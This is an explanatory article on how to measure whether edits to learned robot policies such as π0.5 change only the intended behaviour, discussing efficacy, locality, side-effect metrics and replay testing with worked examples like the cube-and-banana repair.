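# Measuring how selectively an edit to a learned robot policy changes behaviour

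## Learned robot policies and the ways they are edited

A learned robot policy is a controller, nearly always a neural network, that maps what a robot senses, and often a written instruction, to the robot's next movements. Engineers record people steering the robot through tasks and train the network to reproduce what they did. The trained policy usually has faults. For example, it may reach for the wrong object when an instruction contains an unfamiliar word, or stall a few centimetres above a button. Training a new policy is slow and expensive, so researchers change the existing one to repair a fault, remove a behaviour or add a skill. Such a deliberate change is called an edit. Because a network has no separate part for each behaviour, an edit that fixes one grasp may also disrupt others that already worked. Selectivity is, roughly, the degree to which an edit makes the intended change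 and leaves everything else alone.

### How a vision-language-action policy works

Many of the recent editing experiments use π0.5 ("pi oh five"), a policy that Black, Brown and colleagues (*π0.5*, 2025) built at the company Physical Intelligence to do chores in homes that were not in its training data. It is a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, meaning a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text from the web) that has been trained further to produce robot actions.

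The vision-language model takes in camera images, the robot's joint positions and the instruction together, and divides them into small units called tokens, such as word fragments or image patches. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) step transforms each token's vector separately. Each step adds its result to the vector it received. Attention in π0.5 runs in both directions across images and text, so information from the instruction reaches the vectors for the image patches. The internal representation of a bowl can therefore depend on how the instruction mentions it.

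A smaller set of weights, the action expert, turns this internal state into motor commands. The design comes from the predecessor model, described in *π0* (2024), in which the expert accounts for 300 million of 3.3 billion parameters. The expert starts from random noise and refines it over ten steps into an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. Because the starting noise varies, the same images and instruction can produce different movements.

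The robot then carries out some or all of the chunk before the policy receives new images. Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, ran a version of π0.5 that outputs ten actions, of which the robot executes five. Coelho and Solowjow (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, had a simulated two-armed robot execute all 50 actions in each chunk. During a chunk, the robot runs open-loop, following commands that the policy computed from an image that is now out of date. Over a complete attempt, called a rollout, it runs closed-loop, because each chunk moves the arm and the objects and so changes the policy's next input.

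### How small differences grow

Because the policy runs in a closed loop, the consequences of an edit are hard to predict from the edit itself. Suppose an edited policy, given the same image, outputs actions that differ from the old ones by at most a small amount ε. After one step, the arm is in a slightly different position, so the next image differs too. That image changes the next action further, in addition to the change of up to ε from the edit.

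In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) calculate how far a policy that imitates a demonstrator can drift from the demonstrator's behaviour. The same arithmetic applies to an edited policy and its original. They assume that neither the policy nor the physical world magnifies a difference it receives. If two rollouts are a distance d apart, and the two policies' actions in the same state differ by up to ε, the next actions may differ by d + ε and the next states by d + (d + ε). The gap can roughly double at every step, reaching the order of 2^H · ε after H steps. They prove that in some environments the loss of task success grows at this rate.

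Action chunks slow the growth because the k actions the robot executes from each chunk are all based on one earlier image. The gap then multiplies by about k + 1 once per chunk, or by (k + 1)^(H/k) over H steps. Over 20 steps, the factor is about a million if the policy receives a new image at every step, and 1,296 if it runs five actions at a time.

These are worst cases, and they are probably too pessimistic for the arms that π0.5 controls. When each command specifies a target position, the arm's earlier position matters little, and Lazzati and colleagues put the error growth at roughly H² instead of 2^H. For physical systems that damp disturbances on their own, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that long enough chunks keep the error bounded however long the rollout lasts.

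Small changes matter more in grasping. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (Abbas and Seraj, 2026) edits a version of π0.5 in which software converts a numerical gripper command to "open" or "closed" at a threshold of 0.5. A shift from 0.51 to 0.49 makes the robot drop whatever it is carrying, and everything afterwards happens in a different scene.

### Kinds of edit

Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples. Gradient descent, which adjusts weights in whatever direction reduces the error, often changes the whole network. Because the error is measured only on the new examples, weights that older skills also depend on can drift. El Español's *Hito del MIT con una inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported that, in the MIT system SEAL, a language model's repeated self-chosen updates degraded its performance on earlier tasks.

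Black and colleagues guarded against such losses when they specialised π0.5 for household robots, by keeping web images and text in the later training. When they left the web data out, the policy showed no significant difference on the household tasks, but it followed instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object markedly worse. Testing only the household tasks would have missed this difference, although the comparison concerns the choice of training data and not forgetting as such.

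Unlearning uses training to remove a behaviour. A typical method lowers the probability of unwanted actions on one set of examples while continuing to train the policy on wanted actions from another. For example, a policy that should stop picking up knives must still pick up spoons, and both grasps probably depend on many of the same weights.

Merging combines the weights of separately trained models. A common method is to subtract one model's weights from another's and add the difference to the policy that needs the skill. Abbas and Seraj cite Gupta and colleagues, who raised a robot's success at folding with this kind of update. The difference contains everything that separates the two models, including behaviours learned from the training data that are unrelated to folding.

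In a direct weight edit, someone works out new values for chosen weights and writes them in, without further training. Zhang and colleagues report editing 65 of the 257,152 rows in the table where π0.5 looks up a vector for each word fragment. The edit moved the vectors for words such as "cooker" and "basin" part or all of the way towards those for words the policy handled well, such as "stove" and "bowl". The policy uses an altered vector whenever an instruction contains one of the 65 fragments, even if the new meaning does not fit the context. For any other instruction, its computation is exactly the same as before, given identical images and noise.

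Coelho and Solowjow edited the action expert instead. Their editing agent surveyed 73,728 of the expert's neurons and found six, all in the final layer, that were essentially never active on the tasks it checked. Each repair rewired two such neurons, one per arm, to respond to a recognisable stuck state, such as a hammer having just missed its block, and push the arm towards a correction. About 6,000 of 3.35 billion parameters changed. Another situation could resemble the stuck state closely enough to trigger the same push. The first three versions of the hammer repair either barely changed the robot's actions or caused new misses.

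Activation steering changes a policy's internal vectors while it runs, without changing its weights. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) recorded vectors inside the action expert during successful and failed rollouts. They used these to compute a matrix C that retains directions prominent in the successes and absent from the failures, and weakens the rest. At a chosen layer, they replaced each vector h with a blend of h and its filtered version, with a strength β between 0 and 1. Setting β to 0 restores the original policy exactly, which after a weight edit would require a saved copy of the original weights.

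While the steering is on, it acts on every vector that passes through the steered layer. Miao and colleagues regard the directions that successes and failures share as irrelevant to the outcome, but even if they are irrelevant to that task, they may be necessary for another. Miao and colleagues also warn that the filter can be too aggressive at full strength.

### Weight-space programming

Until recently, people mostly worked out direct edits themselves. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published a blog post in which a language model did this work. They called the practice weight-space programming. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) defines it as a general-purpose language model reading and writing a network's weights directly, using a description in ordinary language instead of an optimiser. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote all 20,486 weights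 of a small network that plays the video game Breakout. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and got scores of 514, 550 and 307, compared with the original 517. They concluded that Astra first designs a set of rules and then translates them into weights. On handwritten digits, which no short set of rules can describe, its networks averaged only 50% accuracy.

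The result that mattered most for robots was a repair to a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra changed 131,072 of its weights, or 0.016%, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The score rose because the edit stopped most of the loops in which Qwen repeated itself until it reached its length limit, not because it taught Qwen mathematics. The Russian article *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) adds that Qwen's score for following instructions rose from 21% to 62.3%, a helpful side effect. It also reports that the same approach did not significantly improve Gemma 3 270M, a model that seldom looped.

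Robot studies followed almost at once. Abbas and Seraj cite two groups who had posted π0.5 results by 4 November. Their own study also dates from November, as do those of Zhang and colleagues and of Coelho and Solowjow, and a trial on a real tractor. The editors in the robot studies had more to work with than Astra had for Breakout, since they could run code, inspect activations and try candidate edits in simulation. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that an edit that raises a benchmark score may therefore come from search rather than understanding. If so, the editor's explanation of the edit is weak evidence about its other effects.

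### The cube and the banana

One of these edits is the running example below. Abbas and Seraj worked in the RoboLab simulator with a version of π0.5 that had not been trained on their tasks. When they gave it the instruction "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", the robot grasped the cube first in nearly every rollout, lifted it a few centimetres and let go well short of the bowl.

The policy has the skill it needs, since the same weights succeeded in 22 of 32 rollouts with the instruction "Put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl", compared with 3 of 32 with the original wording from the same starts. To locate the fault, Abbas and Seraj took 21 recorded moments when the policy released the cube too early and fed it the same images again with different instructions. Renaming the cube made no difference, but moving "in the bowl" next to the mention of the cube in the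 instruction removed nearly all the releases. They interpret this to mean that the policy applies "in the bowl" only to the banana, which would explain why it lets go of the cube.

The repair makes the network process the original instruction as it already processes the clearer one. It alters the vision-language model and leaves the action expert untouched. In each of 17 layers, Abbas and Seraj change one weight matrix W, the last matrix of the MLP step, which turns a vector of 16,384 numbers into one of 2,048. They add to it

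ΔW = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹V

K has 72 rows, called keys, each of which is the vector that enters W at one input position under the original instruction, averaged over six recorded early releases. Forty of the positions belong to the start marker, the label "Task:" and the robot's joint readings, and the other 32 are patches of the two camera images. V holds the 72 matching corrections. Each correction is what the layer adds to the running vector at that position under the clearer instruction, minus what it adds under the original one. Multiplying K by ΔW gives approximately V, so the edited layer adds approximately the right correction when it receives one of the recorded inputs.

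The formula gives the exact solution of a least-squares problem and takes one calculation per layer, with no training. The solution minimises ‖KΔW − V‖² + λ‖ΔW‖², where the first term measures how far the corrections miss their targets and the second measures the size of the change. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that prevents large changes that would improve the fit only slightly.

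With a single key k and a single correction v, a new input vector x receives the extra output v · (x·k)/(‖k‖² + λ), where the dot product x·k measures how far x points in the same direction as k. The extra output is proportional to this overlap, whatever task the robot is doing, and is zero when x is at right angles to k. With 72 keys the corrections mix, but the extra output still depends on how much x overlaps with the keys.

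The full edit changes about 450 million stored values, 13.4% of the policy, but that figure is a poor guide to how widely the edit affects behaviour. The choice of keys matters more, because every task this policy runs, including those with no cube, banana or bowl, has a start marker, a "Task:" label, joint readings and two camera images.

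## What it means for an edit to be selective

The cube-and-banana repair probably alters the robot's movements at least slightly on every task. It could still be selective if the changes it was not meant to make are small enough. Measuring that requires first deciding where behaviour should change and where it should not.

The decision concerns situations, each of which is an instruction together with a starting scene. The target set contains the situations in which the edit should change behaviour. A useful edit also generalises, meaning that it has the same effect in related situations that played no part in building it, such as reworded instructions. The retained set contains the situations in which behaviour should stay as it was. It includes boundary cases, which closely resemble target situations. A plan for the cube-and-banana repair might look like this:

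| Set | Example | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Target | "Put the cube then the banana in the bowl", with both on the table | The robot carries the cube all the way to the bowl |
| Generalisation | "Put the block then the banana in the bowl" | The same |
| Retained, boundary case | The target instruction, with the cube already in the bowl | No change |
| Retained, boundary case | "Put the cube in the bowl" | No change |
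| Retained, distant | "Put the banana on the plate" | No change |

Let π be the unedited policy, π′ the edited one and s(π, x) the probability that π succeeds in situation x. Efficacy is the change on the target set:

efficacy = average over target x of [s(π′, x) − s(π, x)]

The same average over the related situations measures generalisation. On 128 starting scenes that Abbas and Seraj held out from editing, successes rose from 27 to 106, an efficacy of about 62 percentage points.

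The side effect needs a measure of distance between two rollouts. A simple choice is 0 if both succeed or both fail, and 1 otherwise. Let D(π′, π; x) be the average distance between a rollout of π′ and a rollout of π in situation x. Then

side effect = average over retained x of [D(π′, π; x) − D(π, π; x)]

The second term compares two runs of the unedited policy. Without it, ordinary variation between runs would count as damage from the edit. In Abbas and Seraj's simulator, about a third of paired outcomes flip when the same weights are run twice.

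This definition is flawed because the result can be negative. Suppose the unedited policy succeeds at a retained task 80% of the time and the edited one always succeeds. If the runs are independent, an edited and an unedited run disagree 20% of the time, but two unedited runs disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The side effect is then −12 points, even though behaviour has changed. Running the edited policy twice as well, and subtracting the average of the two policies' own run-to-run distances, fixes this. For success rates p and q, the result becomes (p − q)², which is zero only when the rates are equal.

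In AI safety, "side effect" often means an unwanted change that a robot makes to its surroundings, such as knocking over a vase on the way to the kitchen. Here, a side effect of an edit is a difference between the policy before the edit and the policy after it. If the robot knocks over the vase both before and after the edit, the edit has had no side effect in that respect, but if the edit happens to stop the robot from knocking over the vase, that is a side effect, even though the robot now does less damage.

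### Origins in language-model editing

These measures come from work on correcting facts in language models. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced the editing method MEND and required edits to be reliable, general and local. Suppose a model must learn that Boris Johnson has become the UK's prime minister. A reliable edit makes the model give the new answer to the question used to make the edit. A general edit also makes it give that answer to rephrased questions, such as "Who is the UK PM?" A local edit doesn't change its answers to unrelated questions, such as which team Messi plays for. They measured locality on randomly chosen inputs, using the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after the edit. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero when the two are identical.

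Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the method ROME and used the terms efficacy, generalization and specificity, where specificity corresponds to locality. They found that random questions are a poor test of damage. The language model GPT-2 XL scored 24.2% on unrelated questions from a standard dataset before editing and 23.2% after fine-tuning on a new fact, so the fine-tuning looked harmless. They then built a dataset called CounterFact, which pairs each false fact to insert with prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the original true answer. GPT-2 XL gave the true answer a higher probability than the inserted one on 78.1% of these prompts before fine-tuning and on 40.4% afterwards.

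One of their examples inserts the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After MEND made this edit, GPT-2 XL also described the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist. Before the edit, it had wrongly called him an astronomer. ROME left that error in place, as a selective edit should, because locality concerns whether behaviour stays the same, not whether it is correct.

Even so, many locality tests compare the edited model with a list of correct answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found that the language model Llama 3 agreed with only about 33% of one widely used list before any edit. They instead define specificity as the distance between the model's outputs before and after the edit, with no reference answer. The definition of side effect above follows the same principle.

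A high locality (or specificity) score means little if the edit doesn't also make the intended change. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, reports that another editing method, MEND, scored well on specificity when inserting 10,000 facts at once. MEND scored well because it left the model nearly unchanged, and it failed to insert any of the facts.

### When the output is a trajectory

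A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so anyone can calculate exactly how much an edit changed those probabilities for a given input. A robot policy's behaviour on a task is a trajectory, a long series of states and actions. In principle, KL divergence extends to trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities with which the physical world responds. The physical world responds in the same way to both policies, so that part cancels, leaving

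KL(trajectories) = Σₜ E[KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ π′(·|sₜ))]

where the states sₜ come from rollouts of the unedited policy.

KL divergence is rarely useful for robots. π0.5, for example, generates its action chunks from noise and does not output the probabilities needed to compute it. KL divergence also measures how easily an observer could tell two policies apart, not how much the difference matters. If a policy's movements hardly vary, a consistent shift of one millimetre produces a very large divergence, even if every task still succeeds. Robot researchers therefore have to choose a distance that suits their purpose, and any distance will miss some changes. Comparing only success and failure would not reveal that the robot now sets glasses down too hard.

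Rollouts can differ even when an edit leaves the policy's computation unchanged. Zhang and colleagues edited 65 rows of π0.5's word table, then replayed 22 recorded inputs whose instructions contained none of the altered word fragments. The actions were identical. But when the simulator drew the same starting scene separately for each policy, up to 16 values in the image differed by one brightness level. In another check of 360 trials without altered fragments, one trial that failed with the original policy succeeded under two of the three edits. The edits cannot have caused this directly, because the policy never read the altered rows.

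### Nearby cases and distant ones

A locality score depends heavily on which retained situations the tester picks. Han, Li and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing*, using models that answer questions about pictures. These models are closer to robot policies than text-only models are, because they also combine images with language.

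Earlier tests of such models had used unrelated inputs, either a random text question or a random question with its own picture. Han and colleagues made one edit at a time, such as correcting a model's answer about the colour of a boy's shoes in a picture to black. They then searched the dataset for a similar question with a different answer, for example one about a boy in yellow shoes, and recombined the questions and pictures. They might pair the original question with the similar question's picture, an unrelated picture or no picture.

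After editing with MEND, a model called BLIP2-OPT gave the same answers as before to 99% of unrelated text questions. When asked the edited question, it gave the edited answer 94% of the time with the similar picture, 93% with an unrelated picture and 96% with no picture. The edit had in effect attached "black" to the wording of the question, whatever the picture showed. Han and colleagues call this transient blindness and trace it to edits that change the model's internal representation of the text much more than that of the image.

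These scores count any answer other than the edited one as a pass, so a model that replied with nonsense would score perfectly. They also include the similar question paired with the original picture, where MEND's score was lowest, at 0.015. If that question is "What color are the shoes of this boy?", then "black" is the right answer for that picture, and the test penalises correct generalisation. The results for the original question with other pictures do not have this problem, and they are also poor.

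The same recombination would produce good boundary cases for robots. A tester could keep the target instruction and change the scene, or keep the scene and change the instruction. Both tests are needed because an edit can pass one and fail the other. In *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), the SERAC method preserved behaviour on 89.3% of questions about neighbouring subjects, but on only 33.1% of questions on other facts about the edited subject.

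Zhang and colleagues' results show how much the choice matters for a robot. Their best edit changed no outcomes in 430 trials whose instructions contained no altered word fragment. That is reassuring, but it follows almost automatically from how the edit works. The other 335 instructions contained an altered fragment, and the unedited policy already succeeded on 249 of them. Those 249 are the boundary cases. The edited policy failed on four of them, including one that asked for a "rounded container used for holding food" to go on an upper storage unit. Four failures in 249 is still a good result, but it makes the edit look less selective than no changes in 430 does.

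### Why a single score misleads

A single score that combines efficacy, generalisation and locality can be almost the same for an unedited model and a badly damaged one. Meng and colleagues combined the three measures with a harmonic mean, which is low whenever any of its parts is low. The unedited language model, GPT-J, scored 23.6 because it had not learned the new facts. The fine-tuned model scored 25.5. It had learned every new fact, but it also preferred the inserted answer on about 90% of the prompts about neighbouring subjects.

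Averaging over retained tasks also hides how the loss is distributed. Suppose one edit lowers the success rate by 32 percentage points on one of 16 retained tasks and leaves the others alone, while another lowers it by 2 points on each. Both have a mean loss of 2 points. After the first edit, the robot may be unusable for one job, but its owner can find that job and stop assigning it. After the second, every job is slightly worse, so the owner can't avoid the loss by dropping one job, and a 2-point drop is very hard to detect in any one task. The mean also depends on how many tasks the tester includes. Adding 16 tasks that neither edit affects would halve both means to 1 point.

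Reporting the worst task alongside the mean helps, but the worst of many noisy results looks bad even when nothing has changed. If a policy completes each of 16 tasks half the time, and each task gets 32 independent trials before and after an edit that does nothing, chance alone gives each difference a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. The largest apparent loss will then be about 22 points on average. In the cube-and-banana repair, the largest apparent loss on another task was from 14 successes to 10 in 16 trials of putting a butter box on a raisin box. When Abbas and Seraj reran the unedited policy on the same starts, it succeeded only 8 times. A tester should therefore repeat the worst task with fresh trials before concluding that the edit harmed it.

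An edit can also change many outcomes without changing the total number of successes. If it fixes f of n paired trials and breaks b, the net change is (f − b)/n and the gross change is (f + b)/n. Abbas and Seraj tested an edit to a single weight that makes the gripper close more readily. The policy succeeded in 117 of 240 trials both before and after the edit, with 37 trials fixed and 37 broken, so the net change is zero and the gross change is 31%. The gross change is misleading too, because a similar share of outcomes differs between two runs of the unedited policy. If distance is measured by success or failure, the side effect is the gross change minus the gross change between two unedited runs, so it is probably close to zero for this edit.

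A language model gives essentially the same probabilities when it receives the same input twice, so its gross change comes from the edit. Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 2,000 facts into Llama 3. On questions the edits should not have affected, the share on which the model preferred the true answer to the inserted one fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%, yet the most likely next token changed on 23.2% of the questions. On a second dataset, the usual accuracy score rose from 38.5% to 43.4%, while the most likely token stayed the same on only 43.6% of questions. Some of these changes will be harmless rewordings, but an improved score does not prove that an edit left the model's other behaviour unchanged. Later work, including *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), has begun to report such before-and-after comparisons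 alongside the usual scores.

### Unplanned improvements and the intended scope

Because distance has no sign, an improvement outside the target set can add to the side effect just as a loss can. For example, the cube-and-banana repair also made the robot better at picking up eyeglasses and at putting the cube to the left of the bowl. Counting these improvements against the edit may seem perverse, and someone who only wants a more capable robot can reasonably be pleased with the net change.

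For selectivity, though, the gains should count as side effects. Abbas and Seraj wrote down a hypothesis for each edit before evaluating it, and they acknowledge that they did not predict these improvements. They explain the repair as correcting which object "in the bowl" applies to, but an instruction to pick up eyeglasses mentions no bowl, so the edit must also do something their explanation doesn't cover. That could harm a task nobody has tested. An evaluation should therefore report the side effect in full and state separately how much of it was harmful.

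The editor has to write down the intended scope before the tests begin, because otherwise the results will influence it. The repair helped with "left of the bowl" but not with "right of the bowl". An editor who wrote the scope afterwards could list the first as successful generalisation and leave out the second, making the edit look as though it had worked exactly as planned.

The scope of an edit can be hard to write down in advance. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which introduced SERAC, points out that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous. In the cube-and-banana repair, for example, the policy may make the same mistake when told to "put the cube then the banana on the plate", and people could disagree about whether a repair for bowls should fix it. The plan can list such situations as undecided and leave them out of both efficacy and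 the side effect, as long as nobody reclassifies them after the results are in.

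## Comparing actions on identical recorded inputs

In a rollout, the effect of an edit is mixed with everything else that varies between two runs. Replay removes that variation. A tester saves the inputs that a policy received at chosen moments, feeds them to both the unedited and the edited policy, and compares the action chunks they output. The actions are never executed, so they can't lead the two policies into different scenes. Replay also takes little computation, because each policy produces one action chunk per input instead of running a whole rollout.

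### Running a replay

The tester first runs the unedited policy and saves all its inputs at each decision: the camera images, the robot's state, the instruction and the random noise from which π0.5 builds its chunk. Reusing the saved noise prevents it from causing differences between the two policies' actions, but tests the edit under only one draw, so it is worth repeating each input with several draws.

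Next, the tester runs the unedited policy again on the saved inputs and checks that it outputs the same chunks. Zhang and colleagues got an exact match on all 16 inputs they repeated. When the chunks match exactly, the noise floor (the difference between two runs of an unchanged policy) is zero, so any difference after an edit must come from the edit.

The moments to save depend on the edit. For the cube-and-banana repair, Abbas and Seraj saved 21 moments when the policy released the cube too early, 9 when it correctly kept hold of the cube, and 19 later moments when it had placed the cube and was fetching the banana. The repair should change the 21 early releases and leave the other 28 decisions unchanged.

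The banana decisions show whether an edit simply keeps the gripper closed. Such an edit would remove the early releases, but it would also close the gripper before it reached the banana. One of Abbas and Seraj's other edits, which wrote the correction into the policy's output layer, did this. It removed 19 of the 21 early releases but closed the gripper at six of the seven recorded approaches to the banana. The edited policy failed in all 64 rollouts.

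The main repair removed all 21 early releases and changed none of the other 28 decisions. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the repair spoiled one in ten such decisions, a sample of 28 independent decisions would still show no damage about 5% of the time. All 28 also come from the same task, so this comparison could not have detected that the repair makes the robot better at picking up eyeglasses. The 21 removals may also be weaker evidence than they look, because Abbas and Seraj built the repair from six recorded early releases. If those six are among the 21, only 15 of the removals test the repair on new cases.

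### Distances, flips and the ratio ρ

Those counts record only whether a decision flipped, for example from holding to releasing. The arm's path can shift a good deal without flipping anything. A distance between two chunks a and a′ captures such shifts:

d(a, a′) = (1/k) Σⱼ ‖aⱼ − a′ⱼ‖

Here aⱼ is the j-th action in the chunk, and k is the number of actions the robot executes before it receives a new chunk. A tenth of a radian at the shoulder moves the gripper much further than the same rotation at the wrist, so it often makes sense to convert joint commands into gripper positions and measure the difference in centimetres.

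A decision can flip even when the distance between two actions is tiny, for example when a gripper command is close to its threshold, so a replay should report both the distance and any changes in decisions. The single-weight edit that makes the gripper close more readily raised the average gripper command by 0.109 on recorded inputs and increased the number of "closed" commands from 674 to 781 out of 1,440.

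Both measures are useful for discarding edits early. Abbas and Seraj tried two edits to stop a mustard bottle slipping from the gripper, one changing 131,072 weights and the other 1,048,576. On recorded inputs, the actions either barely changed (0.0005 radians on average, with none of 96 decisions flipped) or changed in the wrong direction, so the researchers didn't run either edit in rollouts.

To tell whether actions moved the right way, the tester needs a reference action a*. A convenient choice is the policy's own output for the same images and noise under a wording that it handles well. The ratio

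ρ = ‖a′ − a*‖ / ‖a − a*‖

then compares the edited policy's distance from the reference with the unedited policy's. It is 0 if the edited policy reproduces the reference, 1 if it is no closer than before, and above 1 if it has moved away. In the cube-and-banana replay, the average distance from the reference at the end of the chunk fell from 8.1 cm to 4.5 cm, which makes ρ about 0.56. The repair therefore removed every early release while closing less than half of the gap.

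### The 65-row edit

For one kind of edit, the tester can prove that a replay would show no difference. Zhang and colleagues worked with a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. In one part of LIBERO, ten tasks share the same scene, so only the instruction indicates which one to do. The policy can turn on the stove, but when the instruction was "activate the cooking appliances heat source", it picked up a plate.

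GPT-6 Astra did the editing, with a budget of 50 requests for practice rollouts or replays. It concluded that words such as "cooker" were leading to the wrong task, and it changed their rows in the policy's word table. If Eᵢ is the old row for token i, the new row is

E′ᵢ = (1 − αᵢ)Eᵢ + αᵢĒᵢ

where Ēᵢ is the row of a word the policy handles well, or the average of several such rows, and αᵢ sets how far to move. Some examples from the 65 rows:

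| Token | Moves towards | α |
|---|---|---|
| cooker | stove | 1 |
| basin | bowl | 1 |
| grasp | pick | 0.75 |
| dairy | average of cheese, milk and butter | 0.5 |
| flat | plate | 0.5 |

Astra did not change any token in LIBERO's standard instructions. The edit changed 132,768 of the policy's 3.6 billion parameters. Two other sessions, which started afresh from the same policy, produced similar edits of 18 and 20 rows.

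The proof needs only a description of what the policy reads. Let I(c) be the tokens in instruction c, and let S be the set of edited tokens. The policy's action chunk is

a = F(V(o), E[I(c)], z)

where V(o) is the processed camera images, E[I(c)] is the list of rows looked up for the instruction, z is the noise, and F stands for the rest of the network. The edit changes E only in the rows that belong to S. If the instruction contains no token from S, every row that the policy looks up is the same as before, so E′[I(c)] = E[I(c)]. The images, the noise, V and F are also the same. F therefore receives identical inputs and, provided the software computes deterministically, returns an identical chunk.

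This holds for any image and any noise, regardless of how F works or what the words mean. The same argument does not apply to the cube-and-banana repair, because that edit changes F itself.

The result extends to whole rollouts only if the environment is exactly repeatable. If both policies start from the same image with the same noise, they output the same first chunk of actions, so they receive the same second image, and so on to the end. In practice, small rendering differences in the simulator are enough to make the images differ, and identical actions are then no longer guaranteed.

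Zhang and colleagues tested the edit on 765 held-out instructions, all reworded versions of LIBERO tasks. Success rose from 74.3% to 87.5% on the 335 instructions that contained an edited token, and no outcome changed on the other 430. Two smaller edits also changed no outcomes on the instructions they left untouched (549 for one and 640 for the other). Moving the same 65 rows the same distance in random directions did not help, while replacing them with the destination rows gave much of the gain.

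Most of the improvement came from the hardest rewordings, which replace the names of objects and actions with descriptions. These rewordings made up 174 of the 765 instructions but accounted for 32 of the 44 net additional successes.

The proof does not cover instructions that contain an edited token, and 44% of the held-out instructions did. Several of the 65 tokens are ordinary words with other uses. The edit moves "flat" halfway towards "plate" even in "pick up the flat box", and moves "position" towards "put" even when it is a noun. In two of the four trials that the edit broke, the instruction asked for a round or rounded food container to go on an upper storage unit. The edit moves "round" and "rounded" towards "bowl" and "upper" towards "top". These changes all seem sensible here, but the trials still failed. Zhang and colleagues did not test which rows caused the failures.

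The argument also depends on counting every token the policy reads. In the version of π0.5 that Abbas and Seraj used, the robot's joint readings enter as text tokens alongside the instruction. An edit to the rows for digits could therefore affect every task, whatever the instruction.

For instructions that do contain an edited token, replay can at least show whether actions move towards a sensible reference. Zhang and colleagues measured the ratio ρ for the 20-row edit on seven reworded instructions, using plainly worded versions as references, and got a median of 0.37. Results varied widely around that median. The distance fell from 2.41 to 0.42 for "activate the cooktop", but only from 2.30 to 2.15 for "deposit the spreadable dairy product into the mixing container". The ratio also exaggerates small differences. One request to put cream cheese in a mixing bowl scored a poor 0.80, but its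 actions were only 0.25 from the reference before the edit.

### What replay leaves out

The recorded inputs come from the unedited policy's rollouts. Once an edit changes where the robot goes, the robot meets situations that those rollouts rarely or never contained. After the cube-and-banana repair, for example, the robot reaches the bowl with the cube far more often, and it then acts on images that are rare in the recordings.

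*Let It Be Simple* (2026) describes a policy that received no information about the robot's own state, yet followed recorded demonstrations about as accurately as the full policy, with errors 0.93 to 1.03 times as large. However, it failed in rollouts. When both policies restarted from moments just before the grasp in those failed rollouts, the full policy succeeded in 94.4% of cases and the policy without state information in 5.6%. The recordings contained too few such situations to show the difference.

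Small errors can also accumulate. In *When to Ask for Help* (2026), a fine-tuned policy was accurate to within centimetres on recorded images it had not seen in training, but never succeeded in a rollout. Its errors compounded until it commanded a position that the arm could not reach. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports similar results from a real UR5 arm, which still drifted or stalled after a better way of representing actions reduced the prediction error. Both studies compare policies with recorded demonstrations rather than with earlier versions of themselves, but an edited policy's errors feed back into its later inputs in the same way.

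A tester could give more weight to differences in states where small errors grow, but predictions of that growth are probably too inaccurate for the weighted distance on replayed inputs to forecast what will happen. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) finds that growth depends on the state and that a model can partly predict it from what the robot observes. However, the model's predictions of the growth rate were only a tenth to a quarter more accurate than always guessing the median, and on one task they were no better.

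Replay can also overstate an edit's effect. The single-weight gripper edit flipped more than 7% of recorded gripper commands but left the total number of successful rollouts unchanged. Presumably many of the extra "closed" commands came when closing slightly early made no difference.

The edit that gives the closest match on recorded inputs is not necessarily the best edit. Abbas and Seraj made a version of the cube-and-banana repair that edited the action expert as well as the vision-language model. On recorded inputs, this combined edit came closest to reproducing the effect of the clearer wording inside the action expert. Both it and the original repair removed all 21 early releases and left the other 28 decisions unchanged. In rollouts from the same 64 starts, however, the combined edit succeeded 43 times and the original repair 55 times. They placed the cube almost equally often, in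 56 and 60 rollouts respectively, but the combined edit then failed more often with the banana. The recorded inputs had included 19 decisions from the banana stage, and replaying them had revealed no problem.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar with "activate the cooktop". A half-strength candidate brought the actions to a distance of 0.12 from the reference, compared with 0.42 for the final 20-row edit, but it was not the best candidate in rollouts.

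Internal activations are an even less direct guide. On the same instruction, the 20-row edit cut the distance between the action expert's internal vectors and the reference to between 0.28 and 0.60 of the original in the three layers examined. But in the last layer of the vision-language model, the instruction's vectors ended up 3.2 times as far from the reference as before. Anyone looking only at that layer would have concluded that the edit made things worse. The policy's actions evidently do not depend on everything in that layer, so an edit can correct the part that affects them without restoring the rest.

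Replay is therefore more useful for rejecting edits than for approving them. There is little reason to run rollouts for an edit that leaves the fault in place on the recorded inputs, but an edit that passes replay still needs rollouts to check whether it works.

### Model checking

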